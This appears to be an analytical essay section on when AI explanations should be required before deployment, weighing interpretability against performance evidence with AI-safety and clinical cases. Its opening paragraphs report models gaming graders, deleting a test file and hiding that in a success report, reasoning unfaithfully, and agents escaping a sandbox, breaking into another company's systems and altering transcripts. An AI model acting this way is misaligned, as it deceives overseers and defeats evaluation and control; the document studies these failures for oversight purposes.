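Reading a model's written reasoning is much easier than translating its internal activity with white-box tools, and is sometimes enough to show what the model is doing. For example, an early version of Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. It submitted that answer with a deliberately widened margin of error, and wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

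A model can also show signs of suspecting that it's being graded without writing about it. During training, Mythos Preview had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one, and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. It never wrote about being graded, but at about 10% of the points in the transcript, the autoencoder's texts referred to a grader, including a worry about being penalised for the deletion. Anthropic found no feature for graders with its sparse autoencoders, and it didn't test whether any awareness of a grader affected the model's actions.

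The 5.1 system card describes a different problem. In some transcripts, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, while the autoencoder's texts suggested that it had already decided to do so. If those texts are accurate, the reasoning was unfaithful, because it presented the decision as still open.

Models are also getting better at controlling what their reasoning contains. Mythos 5.1 is among the best at this of the models Anthropic has tested, which the company treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their reasoning.

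An incident at OpenAI shows both the value of written reasoning and the difficulty of relying on it. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the reports on the breach. OpenAI wrote that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system wasn't running at the time.

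METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but couldn't query the main model involved. The agents had believed that a grader would read their transcripts and had researched how to edit or delete them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out better ones it had missed. Henry found no mention of interpretability or internal activations in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51.

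The two companies therefore have evidence on different questions. OpenAI measured monitorability, or how much a reader can learn from a model's reasoning, while Anthropic also used white-box methods to look for what the reasoning leaves out. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has concentrated on finding out which tools solve practical safety problems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, the team's Neel Nanda named Anthropic's study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example.

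For a release decision, a model's written reasoning is most useful when it reveals a problem. If the model writes that it is in a test, the developer knows to discount the result. The developer learns little if the model doesn't write this, because most of the test awareness in the Mythos Preview audits was unstated.

### Amodei's case for interpretability before release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers should be able to look inside powerful models before deploying them. Developers train models instead of programming each behaviour, so a model may acquire an unintended tendency to deceive or seek power. It might hide this tendency during testing, so good behaviour in tests can't rule it out. Amodei compared looking inside a model to a brain scan, and hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most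 problems by 2027.

Because the methods were immature, Amodei suggested requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, rather than legally requiring them to pass such an examination.

The evidence from Mythos Preview supports part of this case. Without white-box tools, Anthropic would have missed most of the test awareness in its audits and couldn't have run the suppression experiment. Henry similarly argues that a model can defeat a test by behaving differently under observation, but that this doesn't obviously work against an examination of what the model computes. That advantage could disappear if developers trained models to produce reassuring readouts, since a model might then learn to pass the white-box examination as well as the test.

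### Nanda's case for several layers

Nanda replied to such hopes in a 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Henry (2026) quotes its central point in *Whatever the Odds*. Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Current methods explain only part of what happens inside a model, and deception could be in the rest.

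Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and has a tool that detects 30% of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. If the tool detects deception, the developer should not release the model. If it detects nothing, the chance that the model is deceptive falls only to about 7%. The tool would be well worth using, but a rule that allowed release after a clean result would let through 70% of deceptive models.

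Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research, including interpretability, to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He therefore treats interpretability as one layer of protection among several, and thinks its value for earlier systems is enough to justify the investment. Other layers would be monitoring, restrictions on what a model can access and tests of its behaviour. The layers help most if they fail for different reasons. Behavioural tests and written reasoning can both fail when a model conceals something, whereas a white-box tool may fail because it never learned to represent the relevant concept.

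The Mythos Preview card shows why several methods are needed. Anthropic's researchers tried to find out why some kinds of misbehaviour became more common later in training. They struggled to trace the change to particular internal representations. In some cases, they got further by searching the training data for key phrases and commands, and found data that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

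Both companies' interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them. According to Henry, the team wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length. Release decisions matter most for these models.

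Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. The team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these work together. It now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding what causes it. One reason is the concern that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally.

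Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text on its deployed models. But Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

This makes it hard to defend a rule that no model may be released until a white-box examination finds it free of deception, because the people who build the tools don't trust them for that purpose. A rule could still require a developer to measure test awareness, suppress it and publish how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic had already done this for Mythos Preview in April.

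## Criteria for requiring explanations before deployment

How much overseers need to know about how a system works depends on the oversight task and on what the performance evidence leaves out. For example, it makes sense to measure test awareness in a language model like Mythos Preview, but not in a mammography program, which can't recognise a test. The table compares nine cases.

| Case | Oversight task | What performance evidence could show | What explanations added | Verdict |
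|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiments with AI advice** | Checking single outputs | How often people decide correctly with the advice | Very little accuracy on average | Don't require them without a test on the task |
| **Mazes and Lean proofs** | Checking single outputs | How often the AI is right, but not whether this answer is | A quicker check in large mazes, nothing for proofs | Require a checkable output instead |
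| **Heat maps for X-rays and circuit boards** | Checking single outputs | The AI's error rate, including for groups of patients | More agreement with right outputs, little protection from a biased model | Require a test on wrong outputs |
| **Pneumonia risk model** | Approval | Death rates under usual hospital care | The asthma rule | Require an explanation |
| **MASAI mammography trial** | Approval | Cancers that screening found and missed | Nothing the decision needed | Accept performance evidence |
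| **FDA software exemption** | Checking single outputs | How well the software works overall | Sometimes a match with a guideline that doctors can check | Require a test with doctors |
| **CK's refused phone contract** | Answering to a person affected | How often the agency's assessments are right | A way to find and contest a mistake | Require an explanation |
| **Audits with planted objectives** | Approval and finding the cause of a fault | Odd behaviour, and sometimes the fault itself | The root cause in some audits, unhelpful clues in others | Use both, and don't rely on a clean result |
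| **Release of Mythos Preview** | Approval | Behaviour in tests the model might recognise | Unstated test awareness and its effect | Require the measurement, not a pass |

More performance evidence of the same kind would not have helped with the pneumonia model, CK's refusal or Mythos Preview. But in MASAI, researchers could answer most of a health authority's remaining questions by following more women for longer. An overseer should therefore require an explanation when it can answer the question at hand but obtainable performance evidence can't.

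### Eight questions in order

An overseer can apply this rule by working through eight questions, separately for each oversight task.

1. Can the overseer check the output directly? If so, they need neither an explanation nor a performance record to judge it.
2. Is there an agreed right answer, and do people learn it soon enough to correct the system? If not, accuracy figures are unreliable or come too late.
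3. Are errors so rare and costly that testing can't show they are rare enough? If so, the overseer needs some other reason to expect safety.
4. Do the tests resemble use? If not, the overseer needs better tests or an account of what the model has learned.
5. Could the system act differently during a test? If so, the overseer also needs monitoring in use or white-box evidence.
6. Does somebody have a right to reasons? If so, accuracy figures can't replace them.
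7. Does the overseer have the time and knowledge to use an explanation?
8. Has anyone shown that the explanation is faithful and that it improves decisions?

If questions 2 to 6 reveal no gap, performance evidence is enough. If they reveal one, the last two questions help determine whether an explanation would fill it. If it wouldn't, the overseer has to find another safeguard, choose a readable model, limit the system's use or reject it.

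How much faithfulness matters depends on the task. A highlighted route through a maze helped people even though it didn't describe any computation, so a hospital that only wants nurses to catch more false alarms can judge an explanation by its effect on their decisions. A lender owes a refused applicant the real reasons, even if they don't make anyone's decisions more accurate. An evaluator who approves a model based on an unfaithful explanation may have checked rules that the model doesn't follow.

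### Gaps that testing leaves

Suppose a program sets insulin doses, and a hospital will accept at most one fatal overdose per million doses. The 3/n rule would require three million doses without a fatal overdose, far more than an ordinary trial could supply. Explaining each dose wouldn't solve this, because nobody could read so many explanations. But the developer could build in a maximum dose. An engineer can read that limit, and perhaps prove that the software enforces it, without knowing how the model chooses smaller doses. The hospital would still have to test for harm below the limit, since a dose that is safe for one patient can be dangerous for another.

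When test conditions differ from those in use, an explanation is only one possible remedy. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. They argue that doctors can judge whether a model suits a patient by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. Developers would have to describe those data but would not have to explain any outputs. This comparison works for obvious differences, such as when a children's hospital considers a model trained on adults, but less well for the pneumonia model, whose training data did include people with asthma.

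The philosopher Alex John London, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, argues that with fuller records of each patient's treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. But if hospitals sent nearly every asthma patient to intensive care, those records would include very few who did not receive it.

### Ambiguous tasks

Clinicians often want explanations most when a case is hard to judge. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient may deteriorate. Six of the 14 said the need for explanation depends on how complex the patient's condition or the decision is. One nurse said a complex explanation is less necessary when software assigns a bed than when it diagnoses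 a pneumonia that could be confused with COPD.

The contrast comes from a single remark, but it makes sense. A nurse can judge a suggested bed from what they know about the ward, and can usually move the patient again. Pneumonia and COPD can cause similar symptoms but need different treatment. A doctor who learns only that the software favours pneumonia can't tell whether it used the signs that distinguish the two.

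Bed allocation isn't always so simple, though. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, the one who doesn't get it may die. One paper in the review by Blackman and Veerapen lists the allocation of scarce medical resources as an area where unexplained AI is especially worrying, because a fair process requires public reasons. The nurse was thinking about what staff need to judge a suggestion, while the paper's point is about what a hospital owes the patient who doesn't get the bed. That patient may need a full explanation even when the staff need none.

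The need for an explanation also depends on whether anyone can learn the right answer. Radiologists may disagree about a shadow on a mammogram, but a biopsy can show whether it is cancer, so researchers can still measure an AI's accuracy. Other tasks have no such test. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes an experimental program that gives advice on ethical dilemmas, such as whether to stop a patient's treatment. Its developers trained it on 69 published cases from clinical ethics committees, and it agreed with ethicists in 75% of test cases.

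Hildt points out that such decisions have no objectively correct answer, so the 75% figure measures only agreement with particular experts. A family told only that the program recommends stopping treatment could not judge the advice. Because the program also shows how much weight it gave to factors such as the patient's own preference, the family can at least see whether they share those priorities.

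Mamalakis, de Vareilles and colleagues (2024), in *The Explanation Necessity for Healthcare AI*, try to turn ambiguity into a number. They would ask two to four experts with similar experience to judge the same cases, then calculate how far the experts agree beyond chance. A common measure for two experts is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The proposal measures disagreement as 1 − κ. It also compares people with different levels of experience to see whether the procedure for judging cases is clear. The complexity of the data can then change the final classification.

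| Disagreement among similar experts | Disagreement across levels of experience | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| **0 to 0.05** | 0 to 0.10 | None |
| **0.06 to 0.15** | 0.11 to 0.20 | Of individual outputs |
| **0.16 to 0.25** | 0.21 to 0.30 | Of individual outputs and of the model as a whole |
| **0.26 to 0.40** | 0.31 to 0.40 | Both, in enough depth to look for new medical patterns |

These thresholds are less objective than they look because kappa depends on how often the experts report disease, as well as how often they agree. Suppose two radiologists agree on 90 of 100 X-rays. If each reports disease in half of them, chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8 and disagreement (1 − kappa) is 0.2, which calls for explanations of both the outputs and the model. If they still agree on 90 but each reports disease in only 10% of the X-rays, chance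 would produce 82% agreement and kappa falls to 0.44. Disagreement rises to 0.56, a level at which Mamalakis and colleagues consider the experts' judgements too unreliable to use.

Disagreement among experts weakens performance evidence. If 10% of the answers in a test set are wrong, even a perfect model will score only 90%. But experts who can't agree on a diagnosis may also disagree about which reasons support it, which makes explanations harder to judge too. Mamalakis and colleagues present a perspective without data and don't show that explanations improve decisions more when experts disagree more.

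### Wanting an explanation and deciding better with it

Rahman and colleagues showed participants two patients whose deterioration the tool had correctly predicted, each with differing explanations from two methods. The participants were not very concerned about these differences as long as the prediction was accurate, and six of the 14 indicated that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But clinicians at the bedside don't yet know whether a prediction is accurate. The study didn't measure whether explanations changed anyone's decisions, and because both predictions were right, the interviews can't show whether an explanation would have helped anyone reject a wrong prediction.

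The study also concludes that explanations matter less once users have learned to trust a tool. This is plausible, but none of the participants reported using an AI-based decision tool at work, so they were largely guessing what they would want later. If they are right, explanations will be a poor safeguard against distribution shift, because few people will still be reading them when a tool starts to fail after years of working well.

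Some clinicians want performance evidence as well as explanations. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic. The psychologists valued the model's explanations and were willing to rely on it for low-risk screening before a patient's interview, but they also wanted continuing data on its performance.

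People may ask for explanations that they can't use. Thirteen clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy looked at a list of features behind an invented prediction of cachexia, a wasting syndrome that can accompany cancer. Seven considered an explanation essential for such a tool. But the doctors who would treat the patients could not make meaningful use of the list, and only the nuclear medicine specialists, who work with scans, said they could.

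Some people who act on a model's output may not have time to read an explanation. Hildt describes a program in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests without giving a reason. It recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, but in a randomised trial its alerts did not significantly increase the number that dispatchers identified. Hildt thinks the lack of explanation may have made dispatchers distrust the alerts, but poor training or frequent false alarms could also be the cause, and no study has tested these possibilities. Any explanation would have to be readable within seconds. Prompting the dispatcher to ask again whether the patient is breathing might work better, since it comes closer to checking the alert directly.

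Asking people to supervise a system when they lack the time or knowledge can itself cause harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot actually prevent it.

### Estimating and testing the benefit

Before paying for an experiment, a hospital can estimate the most that explanations could help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) considers explanations calculated from a patient's data and the model's output. Such an explanation would not help an ideal decision-maker who had the same information and knew how it related to outcomes, but it can help real people because they overlook or misread some of that information.

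Explanations cannot improve decisions beyond the best result anyone could achieve with the available information. If nurses already decide 85% of cases correctly and perfect use of the information would give 87%, explanations can add at most two percentage points. This limit is only an estimate from past cases, and it is too low if nurses know things that the data omit.

The actual effect can be much smaller than this limit, or even negative. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the beer reviews from Bansal's experiment, they found that explaining both possible answers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that influenced a model raised accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. An evaluator who compared real highlights only with no highlights could therefore credit the explanation with a benefit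 that had little to do with its content. A good trial should include a group that sees dummy explanations.

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework by FDA scientists, puts cheaper tests before such trials. Evaluators study whether explanations are useful to people only if the explanations first prove sufficiently consistent, plausible and faithful to the model. This saves money, but screening for plausibility is risky. If plausibility means highlighting what an expert expects to see, the heat maps of Jabbour's biased pneumonia model would fail because they pointed to low bone density, even though that was the visible clue to the fault. *Evaluating Explainability* isn't FDA policy, and it leaves evaluators to set and justify their own pass marks.

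### The cost of errors

For a person who checks single outputs, the value of an explanation depends on what it helps them catch and what it costs:

net benefit per case = e·d·M − (1 − e)·o·W − t

Here e is the AI's error rate, d is the extra share of errors that people catch with the explanation, and M is the loss from a missed error. Similarly, o is the extra share of correct outputs that they reject with the explanation, and W is the loss from each such rejection. The loss from the time they spend reading is t. M, W and t have to be in the same unit.

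Take some invented numbers: e = 0.05, d = 0.10, M = 100, o = 0.01, W = 10 and t = 0.2. The net benefit is

0.05 · 0.10 · 100 − 0.95 · 0.01 · 10 − 0.2 = 0.5 − 0.095 − 0.2 = 0.205

If the loss from a missed error, M, is 50 instead of 100, the result is −0.045, so the explanation is no longer worth reading. The break-even value of M is 59.

Explanations can also make people catch fewer errors, in which case d is negative.

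| Cost of a missed error (M) | Net benefit if people catch 10% more errors | Net benefit if people catch 5% fewer |
|---|---|---|
| **50** | −0.045 | −0.42 |
| **100** | 0.205 | −0.545 |
| **1,000** | 4.705 | −2.795 |

A hospital may do better by showing explanations only when the AI has low confidence. If four-fifths of the errors occur in the fifth of cases where it is least confident, the error rate in those cases is 20%. With M at 50 and the other values unchanged, the net benefit is 0.72 per explained case, or 0.144 averaged over all cases. Explaining every output would produce a small loss.

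An explanation can be worthwhile even if it doesn't help people catch more errors. The radiologists in Senoner's experiment rejected fewer correct outputs when they saw heat maps, which makes o negative and turns the second term into a gain. With d = 0, o = −0.05 and the other numbers unchanged, the net benefit is 0.275.

The hardest number to measure is usually d. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share of errors caught from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 390 wrong outputs in each group. At an error rate of 5%, that means nearly 7,800 ordinary cases per group. The formula also leaves out the value of explanations for approving a system, finding a fault or answering a patient.

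### Published proposals

Several published proposals make the need for explanation depend mainly on one factor. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* uses clinical risk and sets minimum expectations in proportion to it. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) gives more weight to a model's performance record. It suggests that explanations may not be worth providing if a model has no significant impact or has sufficiently proven its performance, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim had argued. This would let a health authority accept the MASAI results, but a good performance record would not settle CK's complaint.

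Blackman and Veerapen find the arguments against autonomous black boxes compelling, but see no general need for explanations when a clinician considers the output along with other information. Clinicians already use practice guidelines this way, even though about half of the recommendations lack direct evidence. Whether a clinician is involved is a weak criterion, though. Clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had the patient's history and test results and still followed a biased model. Conversely, researchers can measure in a trial how often an autonomous eye-screening program is wrong, even if nobody can explain it.

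*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) is more useful because it considers several factors: who receives the explanation, what harm the system could do, which laws apply and whether operators need explanations for purposes such as safety certification. It notes that an expert radiologist might recognise when a tool is likely to go wrong and so need less explanation. Hildt also recommends judging each tool in its context, after comparing four medical tools and finding little evidence on how people use them. Neither source addresses the possibility that a system behaves differently during a test, which was much less of a practical concern for the medical tools Hildt examined than it is for today's language models.

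### Whether high stakes are enough

Many people would say that an AI system's outputs should come with an explanation whenever a mistake could kill somebody. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) defends a version of this view with a hypothetical case. A 58-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department tired and mildly confused. An AI rates her sepsis risk as low, so staff see other patients first, and hours later she is in septic shock. The model relied heavily on heart rate, which her beta-blockers had kept down.

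If a vendor refuses to disclose how its model works, a hospital can't tell a patient why the model rated her as low-risk. The UK's duty of candour requires health care providers to tell patients truthfully what they know about safety incidents. Ibrahim and Hudson argue that doctors must also be able to justify their decisions. Ibrahim and Hudson would accept an opaque program for scheduling appointments, but would require robust explanations before a high-risk diagnostic or triage system is used. They acknowledge that existing attribution methods can be unstable or misrepresent how a model reached its output.

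The example supports a narrower requirement. The hospital owes the woman reasons because its decision harmed her, and investigators could find some of those reasons by entering her record again with a faster heart rate and seeing whether the rating changes. They would need a log of her data and access to the version of the program that rated her, but the model would not have to be readable. An explanation on the triage screen might have prompted a nurse to think of the beta-blockers, but the hospital would have to test whether such explanations help.

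High stakes also make lost accuracy more harmful. If a hospital chose the eight-item sepsis score over the opaque alarm, it would miss more cases. Ibrahim and Hudson reply that accountability, autonomy and trust matter as well as outcomes. They are right, but patients whose sepsis the score missed would also have a serious complaint if the hospital had rejected a more accurate alarm.

The formula shows another problem with relying on stakes alone. When errors do more harm, a helpful explanation is more valuable, but a misleading one is also more damaging. High stakes are therefore a reason to demand better evidence about both the system and its explanations. That evidence may or may not have to include an explanation, depending on what testing can't show and who has a right to reasons.

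### Whether a strict requirement amounts to a ban

Another objection is that a requirement no current method can meet amounts to a ban. Large neural networks perform far too many calculations for anyone to follow, and an explanation short enough to read leaves most of them out. Blackman and Veerapen don't think clinical AI generally has to be explainable, but they find this argument weak. They reply, much as Hatherley does in defending approximate explanations, that all of medical science simplifies complex processes. The Court of Justice didn't require every step of the credit agency's calculation either.

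The objection is stronger against a rule requiring developers to show through white-box examination that a language model is free of deception, because current tools can't reliably show this. But developers could comply today with a requirement to measure test awareness and publish the results, whatever those results were.

Blackman and Veerapen also argue that requiring explanations can limit performance. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can't be better than the best model overall. This is correct if "best" means best for patients. But developers usually choose the model with the best test results, which may not be the best for patients, as in the worked example on pneumonia. When test results are misleading, limiting the choice to readable models can lead to a better decision, even though it excludes some good models.

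If an overseer needs an explanation and no adequate one exists, it may be right to refuse that use. The pneumonia team did this when it gave up its more accurate neural networks. Overseers can also narrow the use so that an unexplained error does less harm. For example, a hospital could use the pneumonia networks only to identify additional patients for admission, never to send anyone home. Asthma patients would then receive their usual care even if the network rated them low-risk.

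The hospital with the opaque sepsis alarm also has options between requiring a complete explanation and banning the alarm. A randomised trial can show whether fewer patients die on wards that use it. If so, the hospital could buy the alarm on condition that the vendor logs each patient's data and lets investigators rerun the program after a death. It could leave explanations off the nurses' screens until a trial shows that they help nurses reject false alarms without ignoring real ones.
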